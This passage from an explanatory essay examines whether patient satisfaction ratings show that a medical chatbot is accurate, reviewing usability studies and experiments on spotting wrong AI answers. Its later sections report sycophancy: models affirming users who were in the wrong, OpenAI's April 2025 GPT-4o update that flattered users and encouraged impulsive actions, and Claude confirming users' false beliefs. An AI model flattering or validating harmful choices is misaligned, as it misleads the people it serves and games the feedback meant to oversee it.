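Mohammadi and colleagues also ran a much better test of accuracy. Ten experts compared React-to-Me's answers to 15 questions with those of an ordinary language model, without knowing which was which. On factual accuracy, React-to-Me won 82% of the comparisons, apparently not counting ties. Across all criteria, it won 154 comparisons, lost 61 and tied 235, so more than half were ties. The experts also agreed poorly on absolute scores. The test is good evidence that React-to-Me was more accurate than the other model, but it doesn't measure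 what share of its answers were correct.

To test whether accuracy causes satisfaction, researchers would need to vary the answers' accuracy while keeping their style the same, as some experiments with planted errors do.

### What people call important and what predicts their ratings

Most people say they want accuracy from a medical chatbot. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, examined whether the qualities people call important are also the ones that satisfy them. In the study, 191 US caregivers first rated the importance of eight qualities. Each then read three questions about children's infections, with two answers to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o, written in different styles such as brief or empathetic. The caregivers rated each answer on the eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, which produced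 1,146 evaluations.

The researchers estimated how strongly each quality predicted satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. The odds ratios were 2.53 for usefulness and 1.81 for accuracy. If a caregiver has a 50% chance of being satisfied above a given level, one extra point for usefulness raises that chance to about 72%, while one extra point for accuracy raises it to about 64%.

| Quality | Importance beforehand | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
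| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
| Accuracy | Highest group | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
| Credibility | Highest group | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

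Over 80% of caregivers had rated accuracy as being of high or very high importance, but usefulness and thoroughness predicted their satisfaction better. Style predicted satisfaction about as well as accuracy did, although caregivers had rated it much less important. The intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. A safer conclusion is that several qualities besides accuracy affect satisfaction, including some that people don't think they care about.

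The caregivers may still have been right about their priorities. Car buyers can sincerely call brakes essential but choose between two cars on comfort, because they assume both have good brakes. The caregivers may similarly have assumed that all the answers were accurate. Accuracy ratings were high and varied less than most of the others, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors for people to find.

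"Accuracy" here again means perceived accuracy. The researchers deliberately left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines and potential for harm. Some caregivers commented that they would trust WebMD, a website the researchers warn isn't always accurate.

Some people also rate more generously than others. By the study's estimates, a caregiver who was one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating as an average caregiver who gave the same ratings on all eight qualities. That is about the same effect as rating thoroughness one point higher.

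### Do satisfied users get better results?

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems faced this question long before modern chatbots. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for the performance of a system such as a telephone service for train times:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, adjusted for chance agreement. Each cᵢ measures a drawback of the conversation, such as its length or the number of misunderstandings. N puts the measures on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ are the ones that best predict users' satisfaction ratings in a regression.

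PARADISE measures task success separately, by checking the information the system and user exchanged against an answer key, so a team can see how closely satisfaction follows success. But its formula is still fitted to predict satisfaction. If patients can't tell right doses from wrong ones, the regression will give little weight to correct doses, and a chatbot that makes dangerous mistakes can still get a high performance score. In later work on telephone services, the group found that users' belief that they had completed the task was an important predictor of satisfaction.

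The evidence from other software is mixed. According to Hornbæk and Law, an earlier review by Nielsen and Levy found that in about three-quarters of 57 studies, users preferred the system they performed better with. Frøkjær and colleagues, in *Measuring usability* (2000), challenged the idea that different aspects of usability are correlated. They gave 87 people 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming and found a negligible correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They advised teams to measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately.

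Hornbæk and Law's own analysis used raw data from 73 studies. In the 39 that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation between them was 0.16, which means that one accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other (0.16 squared). As expected, the correlation was usually positive, in 86% of the studies. People's error rate was about 18% with the interfaces they didn't prefer and 13% with those they did.

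Six of the studies compared people's actual success with their own assessment of it. The average correlation was 0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. This may be the most relevant result for the clinic, because patients who report that they got the right answer are assessing their own success.

Satisfaction looks more informative in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009), which analyzed data from 90 usability tests with more than 2,000 users. Satisfaction ratings collected after each task had a correlation of 0.51 with task completion, compared with 0.24 for ratings collected only at the end of the session. This means that satisfaction and task completion shared about 26% of their variance in the first case and 6% in the second. If the clinic wants ratings that reflect what happened,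 it should ask for them after each question.

But most of those tasks were simple ones, such as creating an expense report or putting paper in a printer. People can usually see whether paper is in the printer, but they can't see whether a dose is right, so I would expect a lower correlation with measured accuracy for a medical chatbot. For the SUS, Peres, Pham and Phillips found a small but statistically significant relationship with usability results across eight studies. They suggested using it to rank systems, which is a more modest use than treating a high score as proof of success.

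### Why people give generous ratings

Some participants try to please the researcher. For *"Yours is Better!"* (2012), Dell and colleagues interviewed 450 people in Bangalore, India, about pairs of technologies. When the two were identical, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. People favoured the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse. Patients may feel similar pressure if a doctor they depend on asks what they think of the clinic's new chatbot.

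People can be polite to computers as well. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favourable evaluations than those who answered on a different computer or on paper. A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking whether it helped is also asking people to evaluate it directly. Gencer and colleagues sent their survey through PflegeBot's final message and telephoned some of the people who hadn't responded, so politeness to the chatbot and to the callers may have raised its ratings.

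Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of what they say. The SUS mixes positive and negative statements so that someone who agrees with everything scores 50, not 100. MeasuringU describes an experiment that compared the original SUS with a version with ten positive statements and found no difference in response biases. The negative statements did cause mistakes, however, as 11% of researchers forgot to reverse the scoring. Agreement bias may therefore be a small problem for the SUS, but a survey with one leading question, such as "Was the chatbot helpful?", has no negative statement to balance it.

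Familiarity also affects ratings. MeasuringU found that repeat visitors gave websites SUS scores 11% higher than first-time visitors. If the clinic surveys patients in the first week and again after six months, the score could rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed, partly because people who disliked it may have stopped using it.

### Time saved and time people think they saved

Self-reports can be wrong even about something as simple as whether a tool saved time. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. It randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. Using AI increased their completion time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced it by about 20%.

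These developers were experts judging familiar work they had just done, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. One possible reason is that working with AI feels easier, and people mistake less effort for less time.

The 19% slowdown is out of date because it came from early-2025 tools. In February 2026, METR said that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than in the original trial. But the measurements in its follow-up study were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so METR was changing the study's design. Better tools may have made the developers' optimism more accurate, but the trial still shows that a sincere estimate of time saved can be far from the measured figure. If the clinic's receptionists report that the chatbot saves them an hour a day, the manager should check the phone logs before cutting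 their hours.

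## Can users tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong?

Satisfaction could still be a fair guide to accuracy if people usually noticed wrong answers and rated them lower. To test this, researchers have to establish which answers are wrong before anyone rates them. In most of the experiments below, people rated wrong answers nearly as highly as right ones. They were better at telling the two apart when the errors were blatant or when something in the answer hinted at them.

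### Medical answers that doctors had already marked

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on these judgments, the researchers labelled 56% of the answers high accuracy and 44% low accuracy.

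They then picked 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 that doctors had written. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. Participants imagined being the patient and rated each answer.

| Readers' rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
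| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. They trusted those answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The low-accuracy answers scored a little lower than the high-accuracy ones for validity, trust and satisfaction, so readers may have noticed some difference. But the gap in satisfaction was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

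In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The readers may have been less gullible than these figures suggest, because some of the "low accuracy" labels may have been too harsh. An answer could get that label even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so it didn't have to be false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, they scored the AI's answers as less accurate, but six other physicians who didn't know who had written each answer found no significant difference.

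The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it sounds, because the doctors' answers were quick forum replies. Some were full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's answers. A patient might rate the same doctor quite differently in a consultation.

GPT-3 is very old by now, so we can't use the 44% to estimate how often current chatbots are wrong. But the question here is whether readers notice mistakes, and a newer model's mistakes are probably at least as well written. The study, later published in *NEJM AI*, tested people on other patients' questions rather than their own. Someone asking about her own symptoms might spot an answer that doesn't fit them, or might be too worried to read it critically.

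### The same answer before and after the truth comes out

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used clear factual errors. The participants were 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each saw one screenshot of a question to a chatbot and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, and put the dose at 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

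Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked participants again how much they trusted the chatbot.

Cohen's d, a common measure of such gaps, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individual ratings vary. For perceived accuracy, d was 0.16. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For trust, d was 0.08 before the reveal and 1.94 after it, which corresponds to about 52% and 91%.

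The participants cared a great deal about accuracy, but most of them couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate until someone told them. Patients whom a clinic asks for ratings straight after a conversation are in the same position as participants in the first stage. They haven't been told whether the answers were accurate, so their ratings contain very little information about accuracy.

Suppose the clinic compares a chatbot that is always right with one that is always wrong, and each patient rates the accuracy of one answer. If its patients were like these participants and the errors were as hard to spot, the clinic would need roughly 600 patients per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the ratings at the usual level of significance. This estimate uses the approximation that each group needs about 15.7/d² people, with a d of 0.16.

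People were warier of medical answers than of answers on other topics. Among participants who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, however, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly from one topic to another. They seem to have been warier of correct medical answers as well as incorrect ones, so their wariness does not show that they were better at spotting medical errors.

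### Satisfaction when researchers plant the errors

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) measured satisfaction directly in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*. They wrote several versions of the answers to ten search questions, some correct and some with planted errors, and 96 online workers each rated one version of every answer. One question asked where to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct version recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended the Penedès region of Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec. In some cases the false version also linked to a real page about wine tours in Penedès.

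The planted errors had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction. Their effect on perceived accuracy is less clear. The paper's text reports no significant effect on any rating, but its statistical results give a p-value of 0.014 for perceived accuracy, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was below the size the researchers classed as "small". Some workers may have faintly sensed that the false answers were less accurate.

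Yet the workers' ratings of factual correctness correlated at 0.63 with their satisfaction. This supports the suspicion that the high correlation in the React-to-Me survey of biomedical users is weak evidence of real accuracy. People are more satisfied with answers they believe are correct, and they can believe a false answer as easily as a true one.

A second experiment, with 27 workers, used one-sided answers instead of false ones. For example, one version of an answer described only the damage Watergate did to President Nixon's reputation, while another also covered its partial recovery. This time, the workers rated the one-sided answers lower for diversity and balance, and were less satisfied with them. This is probably because readers can see from the text alone that an answer gives only one side, but need to know something about wine to see that Penedès is the wrong region.

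### Features that make a wrong answer convincing

Readers who can't check an answer against their own knowledge have to judge it by how it looks. Most language models explain their answers by default, and an explanation makes an answer look better whether or not it is true.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with a response to each question from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources, then recorded each participant's final answer. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer.

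| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the high agreement with wrong answers isn't typical. The differences between the rows are more informative. Adding an explanation raised the rating of Theta's justification by almost three points for both right and wrong answers, leaving the two with nearly the same score. If the clinic's developers made the chatbot explain every answer, its ratings could rise sharply without any improvement in accuracy.

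Length may have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence.

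Expressions of confidence can also influence how accurate people think an answer is. Warren and colleagues gave some of their chatbot's answers a high-confidence label or message and others a low-confidence one, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The same participants' ratings also averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, so the labels and messages influenced perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did.

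People also disagree about what confidence labels mean. In interviews with eight users, some took "85% confident" to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One user thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

A friendly tone may make people more likely to accept what a chatbot tells them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The chatbot answered one group in a neutral style and gave the other group the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web.

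When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer as people using the neutral version. Someone with a 50% chance of following the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of following the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of a warm tone on people's agreement with the chatbot was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot in general. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, possibly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Separately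 from its tone, a chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with what they already think.

### An experiment in which people ranked answers correctly

The best evidence that users can tell when an answer is wrong comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). In the study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions: a genuine one, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For the question of what colour the sun looks from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor fabrication was a pale violet, and the major fabrication was a brilliant neon green that space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

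Each of the 419 participants saw 18 answers, six of each kind. On average, they put the three kinds in the right order.

| Kind of answer | Perceived accuracy (1–5) | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Minor fabrication | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Major fabrication | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 48% |

These differences are much larger than those in the other experiments, and likes and dislikes followed the same order. So ratings do sometimes reflect accuracy. With enough ratings, the clinic could probably tell a chatbot that often writes nonsense from one that doesn't.

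But people missed 71% of the minor fabrications and almost half of the major ones. An average over hundreds of people can rank answers correctly even when each person is unreliable, just as enough tosses will reveal that a coin is slightly biased. The clinic needs to know whether one mother will notice one wrong dose, and it can't learn that from an average.

The task was also easier than real use in several ways. Twelve of the 18 answers were false, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and they could compare the false answers with the genuine ones. The researchers had asked for noticeable falsehoods in the major fabrications, and even in the minor ones the wording was sometimes a clue. The answer about the pale violet sun, for example, began with "Surprisingly". There is no such clue when a chatbot gives a wrong dose of labetalol and only the number differs from the correct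 answer.

A warning that answers might contain inaccurate information helped a little. Detection rose from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones, and people's ratings of genuine answers didn't fall. Such a warning is easy to add, but even with one, people missed about two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

### When errors become visible

Some errors are visible within the answer itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people still agreed with these self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

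Prior knowledge also helps, but only if people actually know the topic rather than just feel familiar with it. In the warm-chatbot experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and India, but the chatbot's answer was the mosquito. People who had heard that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal may have felt sure the chatbot was right. Łajewska and colleagues also found no sign that people who said they knew a topic were better at telling true answers from planted errors.

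A clinic therefore can't identify its knowledgeable patients by asking them how much they know. Asking whether they are comfortable with chatbots doesn't work either, since the students who missed the false claim about Alzheimer's disease were comfortable using chatbots.

Users notice errors most easily when something visibly goes wrong. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error message knows there is a problem, although code can also run without errors and produce the wrong result. A patient who goes to a clinic during the opening hours a chatbot gave and finds it locked also knows the answer was wrong. If these users rate the answer afterwards, their ratings should be much better evidence of accuracy.

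Users often can't tell from the outcome whether medical advice was right. A child's fever usually goes down by itself, so a parent who gave too little medicine on a chatbot's advice may conclude that the dose was right. If the child gets worse, the parent may blame the illness. A satisfaction survey sent a week later could pick up some errors that take time to notice, but it would miss errors like these.

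### Who checks, and what checking achieves

Users can look things up to help them spot errors, and many say they do. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. About a quarter described comparing it with other sources, such as search results and websites.

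Another 24% said they checked rarely or never. Some trusted AI or used it only for unimportant things. Others thought checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick".

About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This is a sensible way to save time, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when an answer's only errors are hard to spot. For example, people who use this rule would accept a wrong dose that looked plausible.

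People may also say they check a chatbot's answers more often than they do. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, although four of their eight questions came with links. People might take more care over a question that matters to them than over a quiz, so the situations aren't fully comparable. But self-reports about a habit that people consider responsible deserve some caution.

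Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which websites people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Some people had a habit of checking and others didn't. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether people checked its answer.

Users who check an answer don't always catch the error. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta was wrong and provided sources, people who clicked on one gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who didn't click were correct 24% of the time, but the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

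In the warm-chatbot experiment, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict getting more answers right. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, which made checking unusually hard. A patient who can compare a dose with the leaflet in the medicine box should do better. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right, but this finding compares different people, so it doesn't show that consulting a second chatbot would help everyone.

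General scepticism also has a downside. People who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but less likely to do so when it was right. A clinic that simply teaches its patients to distrust the chatbot may lead them to reject good advice, such as a recommendation to go to hospital.

Even so, 95% of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. About 81% had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, but that figure counts only those who noticed an error. Someone who catches three obvious mistakes and misses ten subtle ones may become more confident in their ability to catch mistakes.

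### What "accurate" means from a patient and from a doctor

The ratings in the first experiment can show how perceived accuracy depends on measured accuracy. Shekar and colleagues found that readers judged 95% of high-accuracy answers and 87% of low-accuracy answers valid. If we treat these as right and wrong answers, and A is the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, the share that readers will call valid is:

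0.95A + 0.87(1 − A) = 0.87 + 0.08A

If the clinic's patients judged answers as these readers did, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would get a perceived accuracy of about 94%, and one that was right half the time would get 91%. With 120 independent ratings, a result of 94% has a confidence interval of about 88% to 97%, so the clinic couldn't tell these two chatbots apart. The numbers would be different for other users and errors, and the gap would be wider for blatant mistakes.

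Negative ratings are better evidence about accuracy than positive ones. If 56% of answers are right, as in the original set of 150, an answer that a reader calls valid has a 58% chance of being right, while one that a reader calls invalid has about a 33% chance. The 33% is a rough estimate because readers rejected very few of the high-accuracy answers. But Nahar and colleagues found a similar pattern. People disliked minor fabrications almost three times as often as genuine answers, but they liked genuine answers only 1.4 times as often as minor fabrications.

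When a patient rates an answer as accurate, it mostly means that the answer was clear and the patient noticed nothing wrong with it. Such ratings are useful because patients may ignore correct advice they don't believe. A patient who rates an answer as inaccurate has often noticed a real problem, so the clinic should have someone review that answer.

A pharmacist who rates a chatbot's answer about a drug dose can compare the dose with what the guidelines recommend. The pharmacist's rating therefore measures accuracy to some extent, but only within the pharmacist's own field. The pharmacist would judge an answer about a clinic's legal duties largely by its tone and plausibility, as a layperson would.

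Experts also have biases, which may have affected the physicians who knew which answers came from an AI. The clinic should therefore hide the source of each answer from its assessors and have more than one of them mark it. Assessors can still judge only the text they are given, so they may mark an adult dose as correct because they don't know the medicine is for a toddler.

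## Do satisfaction ratings reward agreeable answers over good ones?

If users miss errors, their ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. The ratings are more dangerous if users prefer the worse answer. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's chatbot that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine, and asks whether that was sensible. A good answer would explain that high blood pressure often has no symptoms and advise her to speak to the clinic soon. An agreeable answer would praise her for listening to her body. If patients rate agreeable answers higher, a clinic that uses ratings to choose between two chatbots could pick the more harmful one.

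Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving truthful answers or good advice. Sometimes it involves a factual error, such as agreeing that Nice is the capital of France. But a chatbot can also approve of what someone has done without saying anything a fact-checker could mark as false, which makes this kind harder to measure.

### Advice that takes the user's side

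Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often chatbots approve of users' actions and how people respond. They tested 11 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

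Across three sets of prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people chatted live with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot sided with some participants and disapproved of others' actions.

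| Effect of approval compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict, experiment 2a | Imagined conflict, experiment 2b | Real conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality (1–7) | +0.64 points | +0.90 points | +0.46 points |

People rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, even though those answers made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a team's survey of satisfaction, trust and intended reuse, the sycophantic version would therefore have scored higher on all three.

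The chatbots' approval seems to have mattered more than a friendly style. In this study, making the reply warmer without changing its verdict had no significant effect on quality ratings, although a warm tone did make people more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment with emojis and "Amazing question!". Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so a survey question about bias might not have revealed the problem either.

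The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but nobody established who was at fault in the conflicts participants discussed. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case the disapproving chatbot gave them the worse advice. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, though other people may have different norms.

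The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have disliked criticism rather than enjoyed praise. Either way, the clinic's chatbot would get lower ratings if it told patients unwelcome truths.

Agreeableness had a modest effect on ratings, and so did accuracy. The 0.46-point gap in the live chat is about 8% of the range of a seven-point scale. The satisfaction gap between GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy medical answers was 6% to 7% of its scale's range. The studies are too different for an exact comparison, but an update that made a chatbot both more agreeable and less accurate could plausibly leave its average rating unchanged.

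### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to both the update's training and the decision to release it.

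During this stage of training, the model writes responses, and several "reward signals" score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

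A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

Frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Once w is above 0.4, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still favours the frank one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

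Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Its A/B tests look at thumbs clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, despite the experts' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

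The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. A company that trains a model to earn more thumbs-up clicks should expect more of them whether the answers have become better or just more flattering. Testing more users would have given a more precise estimate of how much they liked the model, but it wouldn't have separated these two explanations.

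OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are a form of benchmark, also generally looked good, and none of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. User feedback was among the signals the company monitored over the weekend after the release, when it realised something was wrong. The case therefore does not show that OpenAI should have trusted benchmarks over users.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem in advance, but a feeling that something is slightly off is hard to act on, because a company that cancelled every update for that reason would probably lose many good ones. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

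The company's own early account gives no figures for the A/B test or for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It supports the claim that user approval failed to reveal a serious fault, but it can't show that the ratings caused most of it.

### Approval before and after regret

Sycophantic answers may also earn more approval in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead someone to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions that don't reflect their own values. In one common pattern, a user describes an elaborate plot against them and the chatbot confirms it.

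Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common type, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this type.

To study approval, the researchers had a language model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of disempowerment potential, interactions classified as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

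The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. For example, some users sent a partner a message Claude had written, then told Claude "I should have listened to my own intuition".

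This suggests that approval depends on whether people have realised something went wrong. A user who still believes in the plot has no reason to be dissatisfied, while one whose message has just ended a relationship does. If the clinic's patient stops taking her tablets and feels well, she will probably still approve of the answer that encouraged her to stop.

However, the way the researchers identified these cases probably exaggerates the contrast. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief included thanking the chatbot or telling it "you've opened my eyes", and people who write such things are likely to click thumbs-up. Signs of a harmful action included expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The classifier would have missed anyone who regretted an action but never returned to the conversation.

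Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of some other part. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People in these conversations might have been unusually generous raters whatever the chatbot told them, and only some users click the rating buttons. Unlike the experiments on conflicts, this study can't show that the harmful answers caused the approval. It is still useful because it found a similar pattern among people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

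Developers can train on human preferences without using raw clicks directly. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen one was disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't share the apparent bias in the thumbs data, but it didn't correct Claude's existing tendency to give disempowering answers either.

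### What wins votes on public leaderboards

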